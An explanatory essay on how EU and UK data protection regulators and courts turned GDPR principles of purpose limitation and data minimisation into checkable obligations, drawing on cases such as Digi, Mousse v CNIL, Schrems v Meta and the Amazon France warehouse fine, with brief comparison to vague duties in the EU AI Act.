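# How data protection regulators turned vague principles into checkable obligations, and what frontier AI oversight can learn

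## What the principles say, who enforces them, and what makes a duty checkable

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, from a hospital's patient records to a shop's mailing list. The central text in Europe is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The person the data describe is the "data subject". Every member state has an independent data protection authority, such as France's CNIL, that enforces the law.

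Much of the GDPR is detailed procedure, but its core, Article 5, is a short list of principles, each a sentence or two long, that apply equally to a village dentist and a social network with a billion users. Over about fifty years, regulators and courts have turned parts of these principles into duties that an inspector can check, and left other parts nearly as vague as when they were written. AI supervisors now face the same task, with words such as "appropriate" in place of "necessary".

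### The wording of Article 5

Three of the principles matter most here. Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Later use for public-interest archiving, research or statistics does not count as incompatible, provided that safeguards are in place. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes. Accuracy requires the data to be correct and, "where necessary, kept up to date", and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct wrong data without delay.

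All three depend on the purpose. A hospital that uses dates of birth to tell patients apart needs each date complete and correct. A cinema that has to know whether a customer is an adult needs only a yes or a no. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), from the Article 29 Working Party, then the national regulators' joint advisory body, therefore treats specifying a purpose as a precondition for applying the other data quality requirements. When a controller describes its purpose loosely, it also loosens the limits on how much data it may hold and how correct the data must be.

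Under the second paragraph of Article 5, on accountability, the controller is responsible for complying with the principles and must "be able to demonstrate" that it does.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the two texts have begun to differ. In the June 2026 wording on Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, a page that copies the official UK legislation, purpose limitation covers data collected "whether from the data subject or otherwise", words missing from the EU text. The EU text may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and the member states' negotiators had a revised compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), to consider at a meeting on 27 May 2026.

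### Where the words came from

The principles predate EU data protection law and began in the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with a wider membership. A survey by its experts between 1968 and 1970 found that existing law gave citizens too little protection against intrusion by technical devices. Its ministers then adopted two sets of principles for computer files, *Resolution (73) 22* (1973) for the private sector and *Resolution (74) 29* (1974) for the public sector. These only recommended action to governments. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), known as Convention 108, is a treaty that binds the states that join it. The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) then required every member state to write the principles into national law, until the GDPR replaced it.

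The wording changed a little at each step:

| Text | Use for other purposes | Amount of data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe, 1973 | None "without appropriate authorisation" | "appropriate and relevant" | "accurate and should be kept up to date" |
| Council of Europe, 1981 | None that is "incompatible" | "adequate, relevant and not excessive" | "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date" |
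| European Union, 1995 | None that is "incompatible" | "adequate, relevant and not excessive" | As in 1981, plus "every reasonable step" to erase or correct |
| European Union, 2016 | None that is "incompatible" | "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" | As in 1995, with correction "without delay" |

The second column changes the most. In 1973 an organisation needed authorisation for any new use. The Council of Europe's *Draft resolution on the protection of the privacy of individuals* (1973) explained that this could mean the consent of the people concerned, a licence from a controlling authority or a general permission in law. For the more sensitive government files, the 1974 resolution similarly accepted a law, a competent authority's permission or an amendment to the file's own rules. An inspector could have asked to see the permission. From 1981 onwards the question became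 whether the new use was "incompatible" with the old purpose, which no single document can settle. This gave organisations room for harmless reuse, but whoever checked them had to use judgment.

On the amount of data, the drafting went the other way, at least on paper. The 1973 commentary already explained that nobody should store more than was "strictly necessary for the task". It raised concerns about how much data computers could hold, noting that a magnetic disk of the day stored 100 million characters and that the major British banks kept about 25 billion characters available for overnight processing. The phrase "not excessive" in the 1981 and 1995 texts was milder, and the GDPR's "limited to what is necessary" came back close to the 1973 wording.

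The vagueness was partly deliberate. The committee behind the 1973 text expected some states to pass a special computer privacy law and others a general one, and some to license data banks while others kept a public register. It therefore wrote only general principles and left the rest to governments. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) similarly describes each of the treaty's principles as a clear indication of the aim and leaves each state to decide how to reach it. Individuals could not derive rights from the treaty directly, but states had to adopt binding measures of some kind, since voluntary codes of practice would not be enough by themselves.

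Some governments also resisted precision when others proposed it. When the United Nations gathered comments on its draft guidelines for computer files, the United Kingdom objected to a duty to check regularly that files were accurate and relevant. It considered this duty "too specific and procedurally exacting" for an international instrument and thought it enough to say that data should be accurate and up to date. An inspector can verify whether someone carried out regular checks far more easily than whether the data are accurate enough.

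The 1995 directive required each state to determine "more precisely" when processing was lawful, and states did so in different ways. By 2013 the Article 29 Working Party had found that national authorities and courts applied purpose limitation differently, and it cited studies that attributed this to the principle's very open-ended wording. A company with customers in several countries could get different answers about the same reuse of the same data. The 2016 reform addressed part of this problem by replacing the directive with a regulation.

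### Who turns the principles into practice

The GDPR is an EU regulation, so it binds organisations directly, without a national statute. The 1995 directive bound only the member states, each of which then passed its own law. Someone must still decide what "necessary" means for a particular payroll system or loyalty card, and four sets of institutions share that work.

National authorities are the first to enforce the principles. They handle complaints, inspect organisations, order changes and impose fines, and each such decision binds the organisation it is addressed to. When a company operates in several countries, one "lead authority" runs the case, usually that of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Authorities also publish non-binding guidance, such as the *Quick Guide to the Principles of Data Protection* (2019) from the Irish regulator, the DPC.

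National courts review those decisions when an organisation or a complainant challenges them, and they also hear claims that individuals bring directly against controllers. A court that is unsure what a provision of the GDPR means can refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and a court of last resort generally must. The Court of Justice interprets the provision, and the national court then decides the case. The interpretation binds that court and, in practice, every other court and authority in the EU that applies the same words. Rulings that the Court of Justice has given since the end of 2020 do not bind UK courts.

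The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018 and took over its task of agreeing common guidelines. Unlike its predecessor, which could only advise, the EDPB can also settle disputes between authorities with binding decisions. Its guidelines don't bind controllers or courts, but they carry weight because the authorities that write them also decide whom to investigate. A controller that departs from a guideline should expect to defend its reading, perhaps in court, though it may succeed.

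More precise texts tend to have less legal force. Article 5 binds everyone but gives each principle one sentence. A guideline may run to forty pages of worked examples and bind nobody outside the authorities. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, fall in between. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. Court judgments can be both precise and binding, but they arrive one at a time and only on questions that somebody chose to litigate.

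### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish standards from rules by how precise they are. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a speed reasonable for the conditions, sets an aim that somebody applies case by case. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes in advance what counts as compliance. The GDPR's principles are mostly standards, although the DPC describes them as "broad rules about conduct or desired outcomes".

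The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the two differ in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write because the legislator has to work out what good conduct is, though only once. Standards take more work to use because everyone who wants to comply has to work it out, and so does every official who judges them later.

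The choice then depends largely on how often the same situation comes up. Suppose a precise rule takes 2,000 more hours to write than a standard, but saves ten hours of legal advice and argument in each case. The rule recovers the extra drafting time after 200 cases. Shop cameras and job application files come up far more often than that, but a rule written for a one-off medical study that links five unusual databases would be used only once. Kaplow added that people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires, so a rule may shape conduct better than a standard whose meaning a court settles years later.

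This comparison assumes that the rule is a good one, but rules can fail. A motorist who passes a school in fog at 49 kilometres an hour may be driving dangerously but has obeyed the limit. Organisations look for similar gaps. The drafters of the 1995 directive anticipated this and decided that protection should not depend on the technique used. They wrote in a recital that there would otherwise be "a serious risk of circumvention", with controllers moving data from computers to structured paper files to escape the law. Rules also become outdated. If the 1973 committee had capped the size of a personal file by reference to the disks of its day, the cap would mean nothing now that a few dozen phone photographs take up 100 million characters.

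Standards survive such changes, but they leave people unsure what is required. The DPC states that the GDPR does not define what amount of data is "adequate, relevant and limited", and that controllers must assess this for themselves. A cautious controller may therefore give up a useful and lawful project, while a bold one may collect all the data it can and defend doing so later. The bold controller has an advantage in that dispute because it knows its own systems and needs far better than the authority does.

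*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) restates that how precise a legal test is and when its content is set are separate matters. A rule can be crude or finely graded, and so can the test that a judge applies after the event. The distinction helps to describe what happened in data protection, where Article 5 of the GDPR stayed a set of standards while guidelines, decisions and judgments gave parts of it content that controllers could look up before acting. Legislators sometimes added detail too. The GDPR lists five factors to weigh when judging whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the original purpose, and the list is close to the one that the Article 29 Working Party recommended in 2013.

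### The four parts of a checkable obligation

A duty is checkable when it is settled what the inspector examines, what evidence must exist, where the line between compliance and breach lies, and who must prove which side a case falls on. For the speed limit, the police examine a vehicle's speed at a given place. The evidence is a reading from a calibrated device, the line is 50 kilometres an hour, and the prosecution has to prove the offence. A numerical limit is not sufficient by itself, since this one would be hard to enforce without the device. Some duties can also be checked without a number.

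The GDPR's provision on children's consent is checkable in one part and vague in another. Where an online service relies on a child's own consent, Article 8 sets the minimum age at 16, which national law may lower to as little as 13. When a parent has to consent for a younger child, the controller need only make "reasonable efforts" to verify the parent's consent, "taking into consideration available technology". The article doesn't specify what the controller must do or which records it must keep.

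By the same measure, the three principles of Article 5 are only partly checkable as written. They make it fairly clear what to examine: the controller's stated purposes and its actual uses of the data, the data it holds, and the errors in them and its efforts to correct them. The accountability paragraph requires the controller to show compliance, whereas the 1995 directive required only that it "ensure" compliance. This implies that some evidence must exist, but the paragraph doesn't name any. The line between compliance and breach remains almost entirely undefined, because "incompatible", "necessary" and "reasonable" each call for a judgment about the particular case.

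The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has similar gaps. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and its high-risk uses include exam scoring and the screening of job applicants. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of robustness, meaning that they keep working as intended despite errors, unusual inputs or attack. Article 9 requires their providers to set up, document and maintain a risk management system. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's nearest category to frontier AI, to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their models. Articles 9 and 55 indicate what a supervisor should look at, including the documents Article 9 requires, but none of the three articles sets a number or test for how robust a system must be or how much remaining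 risk is too much.

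## Deciding whether a purpose is specific and a new use compatible

An inspector applying purpose limitation first checks that the purpose is "specified, explicit and legitimate", and then whether a later use is "incompatible" with it, because nobody can compare a new use with a purpose the controller never specified. The Article 29 Working Party explained both checks in its 2013 opinion, which interpreted the 1995 directive. The GDPR kept the wording of the principle almost unchanged, so most of the reasoning still holds.

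### Is the purpose specific enough?

A controller has to settle its purpose by the time it collects the data. The Article 29 Working Party wanted the purpose described in enough detail to show which kinds of processing it covers and which it does not. The common labels "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" usually fail that test without further detail. "IT security" could cover both a list of failed logins that a company deletes after a week and a permanent record of everything its employees type. Neither the employees nor an inspector could tell from the label which one the company meant.

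How much detail is enough depends on the situation. In one of the regulators' examples, a boutique posts a printed catalogue once a year to its 200 customers. It is enough for the boutique to tell them that it will use their addresses only for the catalogue, that it will not share them and that they can unsubscribe at any time. A large online retailer that analyses its customers' behaviour to target advertisements across Europe is also doing marketing, but it has to explain much more, including how it processes the data and which criteria it uses to profile people.

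A controller can often make a broad purpose usable by breaking it down. An office that processes a claim for a social benefit has to verify the claimant's identity, check eligibility and consult other agencies' records. It may describe all this to the claimant under one heading, but internally it needs the breakdown, because a document that helps to establish income may be useless for establishing identity. The Article 29 Working Party warned controllers not to use one broad heading for activities that are only remotely related. It also warned that longer descriptions can be worse than short ones if they consist of legal disclaimers.

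The purpose must also be "explicit", meaning that staff, contractors, regulators and the people concerned should all understand it in the same way. In 2013 the regulators did not require the purpose to be stated in a particular document. A customer who hires a local firm to install and service a heating system can work out why the firm wants an address and a phone number, but the firm must tell the customer if it also plans to send advertisements. The GDPR is stricter about paperwork. Article 30 requires most controllers to keep a record of their processing that lists the purposes, and other articles require them to tell the people concerned what the purposes are.

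To be "legitimate", a purpose has to comply with the law as a whole, including employment, consumer and discrimination law. The Article 29 Working Party described a business that tells customers only that it may use their loyalty card data for marketing, then secretly charges white customers more than Asian customers by varying their coupon discounts. A more precise notice would not have made that purpose legitimate, because the discrimination is illegal.

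The written purpose is the main evidence of what a controller is doing, but an inspector does not have to believe it. If the notice is misleading or contradicts other documents, the inspector has to work out the real purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably have expected. Failing to state a purpose properly does not free a controller to choose one later.

### Is the new use compatible?

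The legislators prohibited incompatible uses rather than requiring compatible ones, which the Article 29 Working Party took as a sign that they wanted to leave some flexibility. A new purpose is therefore not automatically unlawful. The regulators considered a formal test that would compare the wording of the original purpose with the new use. It would have been simpler to check, but they rejected it because it would encourage controllers to have lawyers draft ever wider purposes. They chose a test based on the substance of both purposes in their context.

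A retailer that delivers a weekly vegetable box may obviously use the customer's address every week. Sending the same customer vouchers for its dairy products, or passing the customer's details to a new butcher nearby, needs more analysis, and one may be compatible and the other not. Secretly using data about customers' computers to give Windows users larger discounts than Apple users is very likely incompatible.

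For the cases in between, the regulators proposed four factors:

- the relationship between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection and what people could reasonably expect
- the nature of the data and the impact on the people concerned
- the safeguards that the controller applies

Article 6(4) of the GDPR expanded these factors to five by separating the nature of the data from the consequences of the new use. It lists encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as possible safeguards. "Reasonable expectations" moved to a recital, while the article refers to the relationship between the controller and the people concerned. The article also exempts new uses from the compatibility test if they rest on the person's consent, or on a law that is necessary and proportionate for certain public objectives. The Article 29 Working Party had been more cautious about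 consent. It thought consent could help to compensate for a change of purpose but did not remove the need for the test.

One of the opinion's examples shows how the factors work together. A bus company breathalyses its drivers before each shift because the law requires it to check for alcohol. The device is linked to the entry system and records the time. Without telling the drivers, the company also uses these records to see who arrived late. The table compares this case with one in which the company tells the drivers beforehand and one in which it uses the records to check whether every driver took the test.

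| Article 6(4) factor | Secret punctuality check | Punctuality check with notice | Audit of the alcohol tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | None | None | Close, since the audit supports the testing |
| Context and relationship | Drivers must take the test and expect only an alcohol check | Less surprising, but drivers still cannot refuse | Drivers would probably expect it |
| Nature of the data | Sensitive | Sensitive | Sensitive |
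| Consequences | Possible disciplinary action | Possible disciplinary action | Possible action over missed tests |
| Safeguards | None | Notice | Depends on access and storage periods |

The Article 29 Working Party found strong signs that the secret check was incompatible. Telling the drivers would probably not make it compatible. Notice is often necessary when a purpose changes, but the regulators did not consider it always sufficient, and here the purposes are still unrelated and the drivers still have no choice. The audit is probably compatible, because the regulators leaned towards compatibility in a similar example, where a government department kept its employees' security clearance certificates so that auditors could confirm it had obtained them. The bus company's case is somewhat weaker, because that department stored only successful clearances, while the breathalyser records would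 also show who failed.

The regulators presented these examples to illustrate a method and warned that different facts could change the outcome. They gave no factor a fixed weight, so two inspectors could agree on every cell of the table and still disagree about the result, particularly in closer cases.

### How the Court of Justice applied the test

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) applied the list in Article 6(4) to a dispute between Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, and the national data protection authority. In April 2018 a server failed, and Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a separate database to run tests and correct the errors. It then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", who looks for security flaws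 to report them, accessed Digi's data on around 322,000 people and told the company, which deleted the database and notified the authority.

In May 2020 the authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000. It found that Digi had stored a large amount of data for nearly 18 months for no purpose. It treated this as a breach of both purpose limitation and storage limitation, the principle that data must not be kept in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Digi challenged the decision, and the Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether making the copy had been lawful.

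Digi argued that the copy served the same purpose as the original collection, since it kept subscribers' data accessible while engineers fixed the fault. The authority treated testing as a separate purpose. The Court of Justice of the EU explained that the compatibility test applies only when the purposes differ. It noted that Digi had created the copy for testing and error correction, told the national court to assess it on that basis, and went through the compatibility factors. It required a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes. The Court found such a link, because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service that customers were paying for, and customers could legitimately expect the company to fix them. It saw nothing in the file to suggest that the data were sensitive, that the testing itself had harmed anyone or that safeguards were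 missing, although the national court had to verify this.

On storage, the Court held that Digi had to delete the copy once it had finished the tests and corrected the errors, and that its explanation that it had forgotten was irrelevant.

The case then returned to Hungary. According to the Budapest lawyer Halász, in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court annulled the finding on purpose limitation in March 2023 but upheld the one on storage, and Hungary's supreme court refused to hear a further appeal. The authority imposed a new fine of 80 million forints, about €208,000, for the storage breach and serious security failings, including a software vulnerability known for nine years.

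The Budapest court also treated the factors in Article 6(4) as examples and thought meeting one of them might be enough. This is hard to reconcile with the regulators' 2013 description of weighing the factors together. Taken literally, the court's view would let the bus company justify its punctuality checks just by encrypting the records.

### What an inspector can check

An inspector can now check much of the first stage from documents, with little legal judgement. The inspector can ask for the record of processing, see whether it lists a purpose, find out whether that purpose was set before the data was collected, and compare it with the notice customers received. Deciding whether the wording is specific enough takes more legal judgement, although both sides can argue from the rejected labels and the contrast between the boutique and the retailer.

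When a controller puts data to a new use, the inspector can check whether it considered compatibility beforehand and addressed each factor in Article 6(4). That article prescribes no form for the assessment, but Article 5 requires the controller to demonstrate compliance, which is hard to do with nothing in writing. Riskier uses may also call for a full impact assessment. A written assessment shows the controller's reasoning and gives the inspector specific claims to test, such as whether the promised encryption is in place. The assessment may still be wrong, or the controller may have written it to justify a decision it had already made.

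How much weight each factor carries remains a matter of judgement, and *Digi* shows how this affects enforcement. The Budapest court agreed with the authority that testing was a separate purpose, but found the copy compatible with the original purpose. The storage finding survived because it depended on two facts, that the engineers had finished and that the copy still existed.

### When nobody knows the uses yet

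Both checks depend on the controller knowing what it wants the data for. The developer of a general-purpose AI model often does not know, because other companies may later build the model into a tutoring service, a search engine or a recruitment tool. The developer can truthfully state that it is "developing AI", but this describes an activity without giving its purpose. Almost any personal data could help to develop some AI system, so the phrase rules out almost nothing.

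The CNIL, the French authority, responded by asking developers to describe capabilities, which they can partly foresee. When a model has one known use, such as measuring how crowded trains are, the CNIL considers the purpose of development specific if the purpose of deployment is. For a general-purpose model, the developer has to name the type of system and the capabilities that are technically feasible and reasonably foreseeable. "Development of a generative AI model" fails because it names no capabilities, and "Development of a model to identify a person's age" fails because it names no type of system. Developing a large language model that can answer questions, write letters and computer code, and translate, summarise and classify text is specific enough. The CNIL (2026) kept both requirements in a checklist for developers published in January.

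The United Kingdom's regulator, the ICO, uses a more open test. In a 2024 consultation, it wrote that a purpose must be detailed enough for the developer, the people whose data are used in training or deployment, and the ICO itself to understand why and how the developer uses the data. It expected developers who rely on very broad purposes to have difficulty explaining this. It also separated the stages more firmly than the CNIL does, treating web data collection, model development and the development of an application based on that model as having separate purposes. A description of the finished application therefore does not cover the training.

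The consultation did not settle how much detail is enough. *ICO Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, records that civil society groups and the creative industries thought "developing a model" was not specific enough as a purpose, while developers replied that the uses of their models are open-ended. Another law firm, Cripps, argued that the traditional way of applying purpose limitation "can't work" for generative AI, because a model responds creatively to inputs that nobody can predict. In its December response, the ICO (2024) kept its view that the stages have separate purposes and acknowledged that respondents disagreed about what counts as specific. It promised only to consider their common request for guidance with examples.

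The critics are right about the bare phrase, and both authorities largely agree with them. Cripps's objection is weaker than it looks, because a developer that cannot predict a model's answers still knows whether it is building a translator or a face recognition system. The CNIL's test is also the easier one to check, since an official can read a purpose and see whether it names a type of system and lists its capabilities.

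The French test is less successful at setting limits. In 2013 the regulators asked that a reader be able to tell which uses lie outside a purpose. The CNIL's own approved sentence about language models does not allow this, because it would fit most large models on the market and ends in "etc.". The CNIL recommends that developers also name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions they have excluded by design and the conditions of use, but so far a purpose can be valid without these details. An inspector could test a stated exclusion, for example by trying to make the model do what the developer said it could not.

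A company that wants to train a model on data it already holds has to pass the compatibility test as well. An email provider that uses its customers' messages to improve its own spam filter could cite *Digi* and argue that the filter is closely linked to the service its customers signed up for. If it uses the same messages to train a general model that it sells to others, the link is much weaker. The Article 29 Working Party also listed email among the services whose users may expect stricter confidentiality, so the context would count against the company. Safeguards might help, but it is hard to say how strong they would have to be.

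### What the Digital Omnibus would change

Under the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, further processing for scientific research would automatically count as compatible with the original purpose, according to *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry. The GDPR already treats such research as not incompatible if safeguards are in place. The change would remove doubt about whether the controller must also work through the factors in Article 6(4).

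The member states went in the same direction. Under a June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), researchers would not need to do that assessment, though they would still need safeguards. An inspector would then have to decide whether the activity is scientific research. The draft mentions a methodical approach, independence and a contribution to society's general knowledge, and a commercial aim does not disqualify a project. The controller would have to justify calling the activity scientific research in each case.

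EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected in March that the Commission's wide definition of research could cover large-scale commercial AI development. The risk depends on how strictly authorities apply the definition. For private research without public funding, the CNIL already requires developers, in principle, to show that the work is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic and reproducible, and it counts publication in a peer-reviewed journal as evidence. A company that trains a commercial model and keeps its methods secret would struggle to prove some of this.

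The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The position would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing, and people would have a right to object. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position clarifies this legal ground and the safeguards. The Council's June draft stated that a developer relying on a legitimate interest must still follow all the other principles, which would include naming a specific purpose.

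Talks between the two institutions can begin once the European Parliament has its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until an agreed text takes effect, controllers must apply the current Article 6(4).

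## Deciding how much data is necessary

Once a controller has named a specific purpose, most disputes about data minimisation are about what "necessary" means. In ordinary speech it can mean anything from convenient to indispensable, but the Court of Justice (CJEU) reads it more narrowly. Under its judgment in *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2025), processing is not necessary if the controller could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights. The Court applies this test to the legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, most of which also require processing to be "necessary", and reads them together with data minimisation.

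Judging necessity therefore means comparing what the controller does with an alternative. The controller has to look for a less intrusive way to get the same result, but it does not have to accept a clearly worse one.

### From the purpose to a deletion date

The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) explain how to build the principles into a system before it starts collecting data. Put in order, the advice on minimisation comes to six steps:

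1. Name the purpose.
2. Ask whether the purpose requires personal data at all.
3. Take each field of data in turn and ask whether the controller could achieve the purpose without it.
4. For each remaining field, ask whether less detail would do.
5. Limit what staff and software do with the data, and who can see them.
6. Fix the date or event after which the controller deletes or anonymises the data.

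The order of the steps matters because a controller that starts from the data it already holds can find some use for nearly all of it. The steps cover the four aspects of processing that Article 25 lists: the amount of data, the extent of processing, the storage period and accessibility. The amount includes the level of detail as well as the number of fields.

The EDPB gives examples of several of these steps. A public transport company that wants statistics to plan its timetables does not need to know which trips belong to the same ticket, so it does not store the ticket number. In thinly populated areas a single route could still identify a passenger, so the company cuts off the beginning and end of the route. A courier that measures delivery times replaces names with codes that change frequently, and street addresses with larger areas. A hospital gives the staff treating a patient access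 to that patient's file. After discharge and billing, only a small group in each department can see it.

The most detailed example is a bookshop that starts selling online. The owner takes a standard contact form and makes every field mandatory, including date of birth, phone number and home address. The purpose is to sell and deliver books to customers who pay in advance, and the EDPB's answers differ by product:

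| Field | Printed book | E-book |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Phone number | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Home address | Necessary for delivery | Not necessary, since the customer downloads the file |

The owner ends up with two forms, one with an address field and one without. It matters that customers pay in advance, because a shop that sends books first and bills later takes on a credit risk. Such a shop could argue that it needs a date of birth to tell apart two customers with the same name. The EDPB allows such arguments, but the shop has to "clearly demonstrate" why it needs the field.

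The example doesn't give a deletion date, but one follows from the same reasoning. The shop needs the address until the parcel has arrived and the period for returns has ended. If tax law requires the shop to keep invoices for several years, it can keep those and still delete the phone numbers and browsing history. The EDPB expects controllers to build routine deletion into their systems. When deletion depends on somebody remembering it, data can be kept too long, as happened when the Hungarian provider Digi forgot about its test database.

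An inspector can check much of this without knowing anything about bookselling. They can list the mandatory fields, ask why each is required, and place an order with one left blank to see whether the shop could still have delivered the book. The guidelines are not binding, so a controller may still defend a different answer for its own case.

### A title on a train ticket

*Mousse* shows how the comparison works when the parties disagree. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required customers to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame" to buy one. The association Mousse complained to the CNIL, which closed the case in March 2021 because it considered the title necessary for the transport contract and found that addressing people by title followed accepted custom in commercial, civil and administrative correspondence. Mousse challenged the decision before the Conseil d'État, France's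 highest administrative court, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

The CJEU began with the main purpose of the contract, carrying passengers by rail. It accepted that this service can include communicating with customers, since the company has to send tickets and announce changes, and that this communication may include polite forms of address. But the company could be polite without knowing anyone's gender, by using a generic greeting for all customers. It already seemed to use such greetings, and a customer who ticked the wrong box apparently got the same journey. A customer's title was therefore not "objectively indispensable", in the words of the Court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025).

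SNCF Connect raised a second purpose at the hearing. Some night trains have carriages reserved for passengers of one gender, and staff who assist disabled passengers may also need to know a passenger's gender. The Court answered that the company could ask only the customers who book those services for their gender. The same reasoning applies to any mandatory field that matters for only a few of the people who fill in the form.

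The company and the French government also argued that necessity should take account of each country's social customs. The Court found no basis for this in the provision on legitimate interests, and added that generic greetings would respect the customs anyway.

On 31 July 2025, in *Association Mousse*, the Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's dismissal of a complaint about SNCF Connect requiring customers to give a title. It also considered whether identity checks could justify the requirement, since French law lets rail companies issue tickets in a passenger's name and check identity on board. Nothing in the file suggested that a ticket without a title would make those checks harder. The judges accepted that many customers probably expect to be addressed as "Monsieur" or "Madame", but an optional field would have served them equally well. The complaint went back to the CNIL, which has to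 decide whether to order changes or impose a fine. SNCF Connect told the court that it would stop collecting titles by November 2025.

The CNIL and the judges had the same facts, and much of their disagreement came from how they described the purpose. A title is almost by definition necessary for addressing customers in the customary way, but there are other ways to communicate with passengers politely. A controller can therefore win the necessity argument in advance by writing its method into the purpose, so an inspector should ask what the controller wants to achieve by using that method.

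### Advertising without any limit

Necessity is harder to judge when more data always helps a little. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta in 2014 over its use of his Facebook data. Austria's Supreme Court later asked the CJEU whether Meta could use all the personal data it held, whatever its age or type, for targeted advertising. Schrems's organisation, noyb, said Facebook users' data could go back to 2004 and included information from other websites and apps.

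The CJEU ruled in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) that data minimisation prohibits using personal data for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of ...". It did not say how old the data may be or which types are acceptable. A platform that deletes advertising data after ten days and one that deletes it after ten years both have a time restriction. noyb's *CJEU* (2024) noted that the Court had left such details to national courts. It also pointed out that the principle applies whatever the legal ground, so it protects even users who agree to personalised advertising.

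In *6 Ob 189/24y* (2025), the Austrian Supreme Court ordered Meta to stop processing Schrems's data for personalised advertising because Meta had no legal ground for doing so. The court therefore did not need to consider the other alleged breaches of Article 5, including of data minimisation. Meta had argued that personalised advertising was a necessary part of its contract with users. The court replied that the contract promised users a social network, and that personalised advertising was a service to advertisers and a way of financing the network. Meta could not rely on its legitimate interests either, because users of a free network do not reasonably expect it to personalise advertising from their data without their consent.

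The case had lasted 11 years and cost more than €200,000, according to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025), and it did not settle how long an advertiser may keep data when it does have consent. Courts usually decide only what they need to, so a claimant who wants a ruling on minimisation may have to bring a case in which the other grounds are weak.

The higher regional court in Munich has since applied the principle to similar facts, in two cases decided on 18 December 2025 about tools that collect data on people's activity outside a platform. In one, the OLG München (2025) held that processing such data unfiltered breached data minimisation. In the other, the OLG München (2025) also found a breach and considered that €250 could be appropriate compensation for losing control over the data. It allowed further appeals in both cases. Unfiltered use is the easiest kind to rule against, because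 a judge can see that there is no limit without deciding where the limit should be.

### Cases with numbers

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they store, pick or pack, and the company used to calculate indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity for every worker. In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, partly because of three of these indicators and partly because the company kept all the data and statistics for 31 days (CNIL, *Employee monitoring*, 2024). Two years later, the Conseil d'État reversed part of the decision.

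| Practice | Amazon's figure | CNIL, 2023 | On appeal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag for scanning items too quickly | Less than 1.25 seconds after the previous item | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Idle time" | Scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Latency" | Interruptions of one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Storage of all indicators for every worker | 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

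The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify a scanner system. It objected to the three indicators because they measured interruptions so closely that workers might have to justify every pause. It assessed storage separately for each of the company's purposes. Supervisors can use real-time data to help a struggling worker or move someone to a busier task. The CNIL considered aggregated statistics for each worker, such as weekly figures, sufficient for planning shifts, assessing staff and identifying training needs.

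ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, reports that on appeal the Conseil d'État found that the indicators did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required. *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, from the trade news site PPC Land, gives more of the reasoning. The 1.25-second flag was used to find storage errors, applied to one of four main tasks and did not make anyone work at a particular speed. The idle-time indicator ignored shorter pauses. The latency indicator covered only the minutes around scheduled breaks, so it sounds much narrower here than in the CNIL's account.

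The court upheld the storage finding because Amazon had not shown why each of its purposes required keeping each indicator for 31 days. It reduced the fine to €15 million, which also covered breaches that Amazon had not contested.

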